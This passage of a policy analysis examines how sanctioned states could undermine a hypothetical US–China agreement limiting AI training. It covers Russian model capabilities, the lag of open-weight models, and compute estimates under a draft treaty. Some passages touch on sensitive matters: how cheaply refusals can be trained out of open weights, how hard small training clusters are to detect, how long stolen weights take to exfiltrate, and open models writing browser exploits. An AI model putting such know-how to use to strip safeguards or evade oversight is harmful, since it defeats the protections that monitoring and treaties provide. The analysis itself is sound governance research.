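There is still some reason to share Clark's doubt about programming. Sber's model card gives version 3.1 a HumanEval score of 0.909, but the leaderboard's separate programming results for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* show 0.539 at the first attempt on the Russian counterpart of that test. The tests are not identical, and a model can lose marks for the form of its answer. HumanEval's problems, public since 2021, may also have been in the training data. MERA isn't fully independent either, since it is on the website of Russia's AI Alliance, whose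 supervisory board Vedyakhin chairs.

A comparison with DeepSeek's models gives a rough estimate of the overall gap. With reasoning on, DeepSeek V3.2 scores about the same on Epoch AI's index as OpenAI's o3, which came out in April 2025. GigaChat 3.5 did slightly worse than V3.2 without reasoning, so it was probably at least 15 months behind the best closed models when Sber released it. GigaChat 4 may have narrowed the gap, but no outside scores for it are known.

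Yandex has done better with small models. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad maths questions, its 80-billion-weight base model solved 88.7% of the problems at least once in eight attempts. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has the same number of active weights, solved 84.5%, and Nvidia's larger Nemotron 3 Super solved 64.5%. On Codeforces programming problems, the Qwen model beat Yandex's, 73.7% to 68.9%. Yandex ran these tests itself and had trained its base model on reasoning examples, which some rival base models lack. The Qwen model it chose for comparison was also about nine months old. Even so, Clark's prediction that Russians would struggle among small open models now looks too pessimistic.

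The same model shows how much a national developer can gain in local knowledge. On WikiWebFacts, Yandex's set of short factual questions in Russian, the model scored 86.5%, compared with 83.2% for the base model of DeepSeek V4 Flash and 62.4% for Qwen. On TriviaQA, an English test, it scored 79.0%, below DeepSeek's 89.4%. Yandex wrote the Russian questions partly from its own users' searches, so the test suits Yandex's purposes well. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* argues that even Russia's most sophisticated companies now build their AI on Chinese foundations. Yandex trained this model's weights itself, but two main features of the design, Kimi Delta Attention and Attention Residuals, come from Moonshot.

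### How far behind downloadable models are

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated the lag from benchmark scores collected by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag was four months on average.

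The lag is longer for hacking and other cyber skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months on October 16, 2026, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two estimates used different tests and different open models, so the small difference between them doesn't show that the gap has widened again. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber tasks as a leading Anthropic model from February 2026. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that attack a flaw in software.

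These figures may make open models look somewhat closer to the leading models than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Comparisons with public models also leave out stronger models that companies have not released.

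Russian users who choose GigaChat give up a lot of capability on long tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. GigaChat 3.5, released the same month, scored 13.5% on version 2. The benchmark versions and the programs that ran the models differ, but those differences could hardly explain a gap of 75 points. A ministry that has to use a "sovereign" model may therefore be working with AI that is effectively about a year behind what a Russian hacker can download.

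### Why the downloaded model and the chips matter most

All three states can download the same foreign models, although their own developers are very far apart.

| State | Best model of its own | Best downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | GigaChat, probably at least 15 months behind the frontier in July 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind |
| Iran | Small adapted models, some weaker than the foreign ones they started from | The same |
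| North Korea | A scaled-down GPT-2, a design from 2019 | The same |

An intelligence service or hacking group can use whichever model does the job best, even if its own country's developers are weak. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that its researchers had used GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users. North Korea would gain this ability by downloading GLM-5.3, even if its universities never trained a useful model.

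A state's supply of chips determines which of these models it can run and how many tasks it can give them. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes at four bits each. Three servers with eight H100s each could just hold them, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for good performance. A model of that size needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token, so 64 H100s running at a tenth of their peak speed could generate roughly 30,000 tokens a second. That is enough for about 600 AI agents writing 50 tokens a second each, though the real number would be lower because agents also have to read long documents and the results of their own work.

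By that estimate, the servers in the Indian shipments could run around 80,000 such agents if they all held H100s. Colossus 2 could run about 130 times as many. Russia could therefore use a model close to the leading ones on a considerable scale, but a large American company could put far more agents on the same problem. Iran could probably run a much smaller number, if it has a few hundred suitable chips left after the war.

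A state with only a few gaming cards has to use smaller models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for such cards matched the leading models within a year. A North Korean laboratory with one recent card could therefore have a model about a year behind, as long as foreign companies keep publishing small ones. A state can also pay a foreign service to run a large open-weight model. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output from Kimi K3, which is cheap for a hacking group, but the company can see the requests and close the account.

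## How a sanctioned state could undermine a US–China agreement

Russia, Iran and North Korea would probably not take part in US–China negotiations over AI. They could still weaken an agreement by training large models, spreading existing ones or giving either signatory a reason to cheat. The damage each could do depends mostly on what the agreement limits.

### Spoilers in peace processes

The idea of a spoiler comes from research on civil wars, where the political scientist Stephen Stedman set it out in a 1997 article. His later *Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (2000) defines spoilers as leaders and parties who think an emerging peace threatens their power, worldview or interests, and who use violence to undermine it.

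Stedman distinguishes between inside and outside spoilers. An inside spoiler signs the agreement and then breaks it, usually in secret, because it wants the process to continue while it still benefits. For example, the Angolan rebel movement UNITA signed a peace agreement in 1991 and went back to war in 1992 after losing an election. An outside spoiler never joins the agreement and tends to attack openly.

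He also sorts spoilers by their aims:

- A **limited** spoiler wants something specific, such as security for its followers or a share of power, though it may refuse to bargain over it.
- A **greedy** spoiler wants more when the costs and risks are low and settles for less when they are high.
- A **total** spoiler wants all the power and will not change its goals, so no compromise can satisfy it.

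States not invited to sign are outsiders in Stedman's sense, but they fit the rest of his definition less well. Unlike rebels, who have to attack a peace to wreck it, the Russian bank Sber could weaken a limit on AI just by publishing language models as part of its business. It would use no violence and might not be thinking about the agreement at all. Stedman's "inside spoiler" better describes a signatory that cheats, and only the United States or China could do that.

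The three types are still useful for thinking about motives. Iran and North Korea might act as limited spoilers if they mainly wanted security or relief from sanctions. Russia looks more like a greedy spoiler, since it would probably build larger models if chips became cheap and easy to get. None of the three states is known to have ruled out limits on AI under all conditions, so none is clearly a total spoiler. These are guesses about intentions, and Stedman warns that outsiders often misread them.

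He also warns that pressure on one spoiler can help another. In Rwanda, the United Nations threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers to make the president keep his promises, and the threat encouraged extremists who wanted the peacekeepers gone. Similarly, a bargain that gave Russia chips in return for restraint could put some of those chips within reach of North Korea, Russia's treaty partner.

In Stedman's account, spoilers exist only once at least two sides have publicly committed themselves to a peace. The United States and China have so far committed themselves to very little on AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how their agreement to keep humans involved in major military decisions would work. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) treated a deal to slow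 development as unlikely but possible. Examining how third states could undermine an agreement therefore requires a hypothetical one.

### Training above an agreed limit

The most detailed public text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It has three limits on training:

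- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which in the draft includes all further training of models that existed before the treaty.
- Any run above 10²² FLOP needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only methods on an approved list.

The draft also requires signatories to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored data center. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A cluster small enough to go unmonitored is therefore of little use for a banned run.

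The table applies the limits to runs in Russia and to the Persian model IbnSina-3B, as if the treaty had covered them.

| Run | Total FLOP | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3 Ultra | 3.0–4.3 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | 2.4–3.4 × 10²⁴ or more | Banned |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | 7.3 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | 3.3 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Yandex's further training of Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1.3 × 10²³ per trillion tokens | Banned beyond about 760 billion tokens |
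| T-Tech's midtraining of T-pro 2.0 | 7.7 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |
| IbnSina-3B | 1.8 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |

Sber's large training runs are almost certainly over the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, though the company has not published its total token counts. GigaChat 3 Ultra has 36 billion active weights, so its training would pass the limit after about 4.6 trillion tokens. Sber's model card for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* lists 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens. Training on each of them once would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not counting any text written by people.

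GigaChat 3.5 Ultra would pass the limit at about 6 trillion tokens, and Sber had already used 9.5 trillion to train a much smaller model in 2024. Training in 8-bit numbers would not lower the count, because the draft counts every operation in full, regardless of precision. Sber released GigaChat 4 under an MIT license in late November 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*. GigaChat 4 has 41 billion active weights and would pass the limit at about 4.1 trillion tokens.

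Exceeding the limit does not make GigaChat dangerous, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the level at which they expect danger from current methods, to leave a margin for better methods. By their count, between 50 and 100 models were already over it by mid-2025. But if Washington and Beijing stopped all runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and Russia stayed out, Sber could be making some of the largest new training runs in the world. South Korea would be in a similar position, since the A.X K2 model took about as much computing as GigaChat. Under the draft, signatories would presume that any unauthorized run above the limit was an attempt to build superintelligence.

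A run of this size could also be hard to find. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data center with about 10,000 H100s but would have great difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. They are unsure about 1,000. Russia could therefore break a low limit now, possibly without anyone noticing. Iran and North Korea are not known to have enough chips in one place.

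A higher limit is much harder to break. A developer would need about 29,000 H100s at the same 40% utilization to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, and a cluster of that size is difficult to hide.

### How long catching up would take

If the United States and China stopped at a higher level, how soon could Russia match them? A simple estimate is

years to reach the cap = ln(cap ÷ present run) ÷ ln(c × e)

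where c is the yearly growth in the computing used for a state's largest run and e is the yearly gain in efficiency. Both are multiples, so 2 means doubling. Efficiency counts because better methods let a small run do the work of a larger one. The formula therefore gives the time until Russia could match what a run at the cap would achieve with today's methods.

The two cases below rest on assumptions. "Pessimistic" means bad for the agreement.

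| Assumption | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Present run (FLOP) | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Yearly growth in compute (c) | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Yearly gain in efficiency (e) | 3 | 1.3 |

Past trends give some support to the pessimistic numbers. Russia's largest known training run grew by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.5 a year between YaLM-100B in June 2022 and GigaChat 3 Ultra in November 2025. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. The optimistic numbers apply to a world in which chip controls work well and leading laboratories stop publishing better methods, and they have no similar basis in past trends.

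For a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the pessimistic case gives

ln(10²⁶ ÷ 4.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ ln(2.5 × 3) = 3.15 ÷ 2.01 ≈ 1.6 years

Other caps give very different answers:

| Cap (FLOP) | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Already passed | Already passed |
| 10²⁵ | 5 months | 2.7 years |
| 10²⁶ | 1.6 years | 7.9 years |
| 5 × 10²⁶, about the size of Grok 4's run | 2.4 years | 11.5 years |

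In the pessimistic case, more efficient methods contribute slightly more than growth in computing. Russia would match a 10²⁶ FLOP run in 2.9 years with better methods alone, or in 3.4 years with growth in computing alone. With both, the final run would use only about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The servers in the Indian shipments could do that in about two months, if they all held H100s and Russia put them in one cluster.

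Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2. For this reason, they would ban research into more efficient training and forbid signatories to publish or teach it.

The formula wrongly treats computing as the main obstacle. Sber is held back more by its post-training methods, which it could improve quickly if somebody published better ones or sold them to it. But American and Chinese companies might keep improving their own methods under the cap. Russia could then close the gap only by using more computing, and would need 3.4 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in the pessimistic case and 19 in the optimistic one.

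### Copying, altering and republishing weights

A state that can't train a good model itself can still keep another developer's model available. It needs a copy of the weights, a website and, if it wants to change the model, a modest number of chips. All three states could do this today, as could an individual with enough storage.

Small changes to an open-weight model take little computing. Training the refusals out of Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active weights, would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if the developer used 100 million tokens of examples. That is less than a hundredth of the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights already public. Their limit on post-training is meant to prevent only large improvements, like the one Yandex made by training Qwen on trillions more tokens.

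The draft's limit on clusters would do more to restrain users of the largest models. It covers memory as well as speed, and 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes in total. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits each. Anyone in a signatory country who wanted to hold the whole model on AI chips would therefore need a monitored data center, but the rule would not apply in Russia.

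Republishing a model has little effect while the original is still online. It would matter if China and the United States took models down, because a Russian site such as GitVerse could then become the place to get them. An old model normally loses value as better ones appear, but if an agreement froze progress, the copy would stay about as close to the leading models as it was on the day of signing.

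The US and Chinese governments currently support open models. In July 2026 they were among 21 Asia-Pacific economies that endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance," according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Russia belongs to the same group. Hall points out in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that safeguards controlled by the developer are of limited use once other people have the weights. A promise of strong security would therefore have to deal with copies that none of the signatories controls.

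### Hosting foreign developers or data centers

If an agreement restricted AI work in America and China, some researchers and companies would look for somewhere else to do it. A host country would have to offer them chips, electricity, money and protection from foreign law. Russia has some of each, but Iran and North Korea are short of both electricity and suitable chips.

People would be easier to move than hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to the most advanced work. A few dozen specialists in reinforcement learning could help Sber a good deal, since its models are weakest where such training matters most. They could also work remotely.

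The draft covers the case of a company in one country whose employee lives in a second and operates chips in a third. It requires every signatory to stop its part of the arrangement, which leaves a gap if the chips are in a country that has not signed.

Bringing chips into Russia would be much harder. Signatories would refuse almost all sales of AI chips to countries outside the treaty and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A foreign developer would therefore have to ship its hardware before the rules took effect, smuggle it, or use what Russia already has. Scher and colleagues would let outsiders rent chips in signatory countries, but only under monitoring.

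Russia is also an unattractive place for AI developers to move to escape an agreement. Skilled people have been leaving since 2022, and an American who went to work for Sber would break US sanctions. A company that wanted to escape an agreement would be better off in a Gulf state or Southeast Asia, where it could already buy good chips and its staff would be willing to live. Sanctioned states are therefore most likely to attract developers who have no better option.

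### Stealing weights

Stealing a finished model is the only way a sanctioned state could catch up with the leading companies in a single day. The state would get the benefit of a training run that might have taken 10²⁶ FLOP or more, without needing the chips, data or methods behind it.

The hard part of stealing a model's weights is reaching the restricted servers where companies keep them and getting so much data out without setting off an alarm. The transfer itself is not a great obstacle. A 1.4-terabyte file, the size of Kimi K3 at four bits per weight, would take about three hours to send at one gigabit per second. A thief who sent it at a hundredth of that speed to avoid attention would need about 13 days.

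Russia and North Korea have the most obvious means of stealing model weights, because both have experienced state hackers. North Korea could also use its IT workers inside foreign companies. There is no public evidence that any of the three states has stolen the weights of a leading closed model, but this is not very reassuring, because a successful thief would have good reason to hide the theft.

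A stolen model has its own limits. The thief would need servers to run it, and possibly software that the owner never released. North Korea could use such a model for a few valuable jobs, such as finding flaws in a cryptocurrency exchange, but could not give it to thousands of agents. The thief would also miss later versions, which matters a great deal while models improve every few months. It would matter much less under a freeze, when the stolen model would remain close to the best available for years. An agreement that slowed progress would therefore make theft more rewarding.

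If a state secretly stole a model's weights, it would gain an advantage, but the agreement would survive. Publishing the weights would do far more damage, because everyone could then use a model that the two governments had agreed to keep private. A state at war might publish them out of spite or to deprive its enemy of an advantage, although it would lose its own advantage too.

### Giving Washington or Beijing a reason, or a cover, to cheat

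A third state could also bring down an agreement without having a good model. It would only have to make either the United States or China doubt that the agreement was still worth keeping.

Scher and colleagues name countries outside the treaty and secret projects in member countries as threats. They expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. An official in Washington who already disliked the agreement could use a large training run in Russia to argue for leaving, even if the resulting model was mediocre. The argument could succeed even if it were unsound, as long as it persuaded people who could not inspect the Russian data center.

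Russia could also provide cover for Chinese violations of the agreement. If American satellites found a new data center in Siberia filled with Huawei chips, it might belong to Sber, which hopes to use Chinese chips, or it might be a Chinese project moved abroad to avoid inspectors. The two would look much the same from above, and Beijing could truthfully describe Sber's project while secretly running its own.

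The draft treaty's inspection rules would not guarantee access to a suspected site in a sanctioned state. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the approval of the treaty's executive council. The council would start with two members, the United States and China, so either could block a visit. Even if both agreed, a country outside the treaty would have no duty to admit the inspectors.

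Iran and North Korea could undermine an agreement through cyberattacks. Because AI-written code is harder to trace, the United States might blame China for a North Korean attack. This mistake would be most dangerous to an agreement about AI misuse, because the attack would look like a direct violation.

Such plans would probably fail. China would have to trust Russia with some of its best technology, and one defector or intercepted message could expose the arrangement. It would often be easier for a government to cheat by hiding chips in its own military sites, where the draft agreement allows lighter monitoring. A sanctioned state is more likely to undermine the agreement by giving a party a reason to leave than by providing cover for cheating, because giving a reason to leave requires no secret cooperation.

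### Do third states make a two-party limit futile?

The argument that a US–China agreement would be futile starts from the claim that superintelligence would be dangerous wherever it was built. If so, an agreement that binds only the leaders would leave the danger in place, because the next developer could take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think that under a US–China agreement without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. This second estimate is close to the pessimistic results for Russia above.

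Followers also gain ground over time, because a fixed limit keeps the leaders in place while better methods reduce the number of chips everyone else needs. Scher and colleagues point out that if computing needs kept falling threefold a year, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough. No inspectorate could monitor those computers. Every follower can also start for free from weights that are already public.

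People who think third states are too weak to matter can reply that progress in Russia, Iran and North Korea would slow sharply if American and Chinese companies stopped publishing the models and methods that developers there rely on. This makes the pessimistic case hard to defend, because the threefold yearly gain in efficiency it assumes comes mostly from research done in the United States and China.

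The United States and China would also keep a large reserve of computing power. The American data center Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks, assuming it has the computing power of 1.2 million H100s running at 40% of peak speed. If Russia approached the limit after several years of effort, either signatory could pull ahead again almost immediately.

Research on civil wars gives this side some support. In *Partial Peace*, Nilsson (2008) found that when a settlement left some rebel groups out, continued fighting by those groups did not make the signatories more likely to return to war with each other. The signatories knew who was missing when they signed. Washington and Beijing would also know that Russia was outside the agreement, and could choose limits that made sense without it. The comparison is loose, since a rebel group can't suddenly acquire a weapon that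 threatens everyone.

Much of the disagreement is about what the two governments fear. If each mainly fears falling behind the other, a weak third state changes little, and the ability of the US and China to restart quickly is reassuring. If they fear that anyone might build superintelligence, restarting would bring about what they had agreed to prevent. Even then, calling the agreement "futile" is too strong, because a delay of two to ten years would be very valuable to people who want time for safety research. Third states limit how long such an agreement can last, and that limit depends heavily on how high the cap is and how much research the US and China keep publishing.

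The sanctioned states would probably not be the first to reach a limit set by the agreement. South Korea has trained a model as large as GigaChat and, like France and the Gulf states, can buy the best American chips. A US–China agreement could therefore fail because of a country friendly to the United States, even if both parties monitored Russia closely.

### How the answer changes with what the agreement limits

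Russia could undermine a US–China cap on frontier training, while Iran and North Korea have almost no ability to do so. How much Russia could do depends on the level of the cap. Sber has already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, so if the cap were set there, the signatories would have to include Russia or accept a visible exception from the first day. If the cap were 10²⁶ FLOP or higher, Russia would need years to exceed it, and its preparations would probably be visible.

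Russia would find it hard to undermine a US–China agreement on releasing weights with its own models. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing their strongest models, people would keep the copies they had, but Sber could not easily replace the new models that were no longer being released. It would have to publish something better than the best models already in circulation, and nothing it has released so far comes close. Russian developers would also suffer, since most of them build on new Chinese releases. The serious danger is that someone steals the weights of an unreleased model and publishes them, which could undo the agreement within hours. North Korea might manage this as well as Russia.

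Limits on misuse are the easiest part of an agreement for sanctioned states to defeat. Washington wants to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors, but hackers who work for a state can already download them. Kimsuky, which has its own server for language models, could try attacks like Epoch AI's on Firefox without further help from abroad. Washington and Beijing could fail to prevent these attacks even if both kept every promise they had made to each other.

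## What Washington and Beijing could do about it

Russian and Iranian developers depend on models that American and Chinese companies could stop publishing. This gives Washington and Beijing some leverage, but only over models not yet released. China has further influence through chips, computing and trade, though there is little evidence that it would use this influence to hold back Russian AI.

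### What a halt in releases would take away

If both countries stopped publishing the weights of strong models, T-Tech could keep adapting the Qwen models it already has but couldn't build on newer ones. The company built both T-pro 1.0 and T-pro 2.0 on models no more than about three months old, so the cutoff would probably affect its next version.

Sber and Yandex would lose less, because they can pretrain their own models. The best downloadable model was about three months behind the best closed ones in December 2026, and GigaChat 3.5 was probably at least 15 months behind in July. If Sber stayed that far behind the frontier, it would need about a year to match the foreign models already in circulation. If Chinese companies also stopped publishing the designs that Sber borrows, Sber could plausibly advance at half the frontier's speed. It would then need two years to match those foreign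 models, which by that time would be 27 months behind the frontier.

Iranian developers would notice later. Many of their projects start from models that are already a year or more old, and general models such as Gemma and Qwen have outscored models specialized for Persian. Developers could therefore improve their projects for a while by switching to better models that are already public. But once those became outdated, no Iranian company could replace them. Old models also lack information about recent events and new programming tools, and further training only partly fixes this.

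State hackers would keep GLM-5.3 and the other models they have. These would slowly become less useful against regularly updated software, as defenders with newer models found and fixed the flaws these models can find. Some hackers would go back to using false names on closed services, whose providers can at least see their requests.

If the United States and China, the two largest suppliers of open-weight models, stopped releasing them, companies in other countries would continue. Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada and Upstage in South Korea have all released weights, and a halt would give them more users. Washington could press these companies' governments to join the halt, but each country would be giving up a commercial opportunity.

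### China's draft export controls

US export law does not cover published weights, so Washington would need a new rule to stop American releases. Beijing started writing such a rule on October 16, 2026, when two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). The public had until November 15 to comment, and no final version is known.

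China's draft export controls would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. They would also ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Models with more than 2 trillion parameters would need an export license.

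The exceptions greatly weaken the draft as a limit on open weights. It exempts models that are already open and would automatically license future open releases, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). The commerce ministry described the licensing process as practically "apply and export" in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The size threshold is also too high to cover the models that Russian companies build on. Yandex started Alice AI from a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, less than an eighth of the threshold.

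A second exception directly benefits some of the sanctioned states. The ministry promised extra help with technology exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Russia signed the organization's founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, according to Xinhua's *29 стран подписали соглашение об учреждении Всемирной организации сотрудничества* (2026), and Iran joined the founders later that month. As drafted, China's first broad controls on AI exports could therefore make some transfers to Russia and Iran easier.

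Beijing has considered going further. Officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models and toughening penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). But the October draft exempts access through websites, apps and APIs, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the model that Epoch AI used to attack Firefox, could be downloaded within days of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

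In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop its companies from releasing weights. He concludes that officials did not see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Open releases bring Chinese companies users, investment and talent, and undercut expensive American rivals. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would end the policy of allowing them, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks a cyber threat to China's own interests could.

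He also notes that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve all their customers while training new models. Publishing weights lets other people supply the hardware. American chip controls may therefore encourage the releases that Russia and Iran benefit from. Washington might have to offer China more chips in return for fewer releases, but it has so far kept chip controls out of the talks.

Beijing has its own reason to prefer APIs to weights. China could at any time cut off a Russian bank that rents access to Qwen from Alibaba, but a bank that runs the model on its own servers no longer needs Alibaba. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a sign that Beijing wants others to know it can stop the supply. If China ever uses that power, it may do so to gain influence over its customers rather than to keep a promise to Washington.

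### The case against restricting releases

Most people who download open models have nothing to do with sanctioned governments. If China cut off access to its open models, The Straits Times expects that start-ups and research institutions worldwide would be hurt more than China's own AI industry. Businesses would pay more, and developers working in smaller languages would have to rely on whichever languages foreign companies chose to support. The University of Havana's researchers could not have made Cecilia without another developer's weights.

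Safety research would suffer too. Outside researchers need weights to study what happens inside a model, to test how easily its refusals can be removed and to look for hidden behavior. A company can give researchers access to a closed model, but the company then decides who gets to examine it. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that the government monitor open weights but not restrict them yet. The evidence has changed since then, because downloadable models can now write working attacks on a major browser.

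A halt would also help the Russian companies most able to do without foreign models. Sber already stands to gain from rules that favor "sovereign" AI. If Qwen stopped improving, Russian ministries would have less reason to complain about having to use GigaChat, and the state would have more reason to pay for Sber's chips.

A delay would harm legitimate users less than a ban. The two governments could agree to have companies test their strongest models for hacking ability and hold back dangerous ones for, say, six months while software makers fix the flaws those models could exploit. The best downloadable model would then be about nine months behind the frontier instead of three. Companies could still release smaller models, including those that T-Tech and most universities use, as before.

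Such a limit would be unusually easy to monitor, because companies publish weights in public. Leaks would be harder to judge, because Washington could not easily tell whether a Chinese model had reached a Russian website through theft or with Beijing's help. Both governments would therefore have to protect unreleased weights much better, which they could do without Moscow's or Pyongyang's consent.

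### What influence China has

About a third of Russia's foreign trade is with China, but that trade makes up only about 4% of China's total. American officials said in 2024 that China supplied around 90% of Russia's imported microelectronics. Sber wants Chinese chips for GigaChat. In February 2025 its deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters that the bank planned joint research with Chinese scientists, but he did not name them or their institutions. A few weeks earlier, Vladimir Putin had told the government and Sber to cooperate with China on AI.

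Withholding chips would be the easiest step for Beijing, because Huawei cannot make enough of them even for Chinese customers. Rented computing is harder to judge. The October draft offers automatic licenses to Chinese companies that build and run their own data centers abroad, and the ministry's explanation doesn't exclude Russia.

China has never joined the sanctions on Russia, but its companies do respond to American threats. In December 2023 the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military suppliers, and over the following months several large Chinese banks delayed or refused Russian payments. Washington could try similar threats against Chinese cloud companies. But this would coerce China and might damage the agreement it was meant to protect.

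China bought roughly 90% of Iran's exported oil in the years before the 2026 war, so it could do Iran great economic harm. It has usually preferred cheap oil and good relations to pressuring Iran. It used its influence most clearly in 2010, when it voted for UN sanctions over Iran's nuclear program after negotiating to protect its own energy trade.

China handles more than 95% of North Korea's recorded trade and supplies most of its oil. Beijing used that leverage after voting for the 2017 sanctions, cutting its imports from North Korea by 88% in 2018, according to Chinese customs figures. It was responding to nuclear and missile tests close to its border, and North Korean AI does not yet appear to pose a comparable danger.

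There is no public sign that China has pressed any of the three to hold back on AI. The commerce ministry said its draft was not aimed at any country. It gave the risk of "non-state actors" obtaining AI hacking tools as one reason for the controls. Scott Bessent cited a similar risk after the May summit, but this shared concern does not cover state hackers.

### Lessons from nuclear diplomacy

The United States and China have already worked together to restrain North Korea. Both voted for Security Council sanctions in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test, and for a series of tighter ones through 2017. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests in that time. The sanctions made its program slower and more expensive but did not end it.

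The cooperation then broke down. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea, the Security Council's first open split on the subject since 2006. By 2023 Russia was getting North Korean artillery shells for its war in Ukraine. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel, while China abstained and 13 members voted in favor. The United States and ten other countries set up a replacement later that year, but it has no UN mandate and China is not a member.

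An AI agreement that relied on the Security Council would have the same weakness, because Russia could veto its enforcement. A two-party agreement with its own inspectors could avoid this, but it would not legally bind Russia.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran shows that a sanctioned state may accept strict limits if it gets something in return. Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia and three European powers to give up about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, for ten years. It also agreed to cap its stockpile of low-enriched uranium at 300 kilograms for 15 years and to let international inspectors visit its sites. In exchange, the other parties lifted many sanctions. Russia shipped more than 11 tonnes of enriched uranium out of Iran.

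Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits in the 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Iran's government would have good reason to ask whether American sanctions relief in return for restraint on AI would outlast one president.

The agreement also let any of the major powers bring back the old UN sanctions, and no other power could veto the move. Britain, France and Germany did so in September 2025. China and Russia refused to recognize the result, and the procedure could not make them enforce the sanctions.

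The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the most encouraging case, because two rivals wrote most of it. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in August 1967. Each wanted to keep nuclear weapons from the other's allies and, to some extent, from its own. They offered other countries access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise to pursue disarmament.

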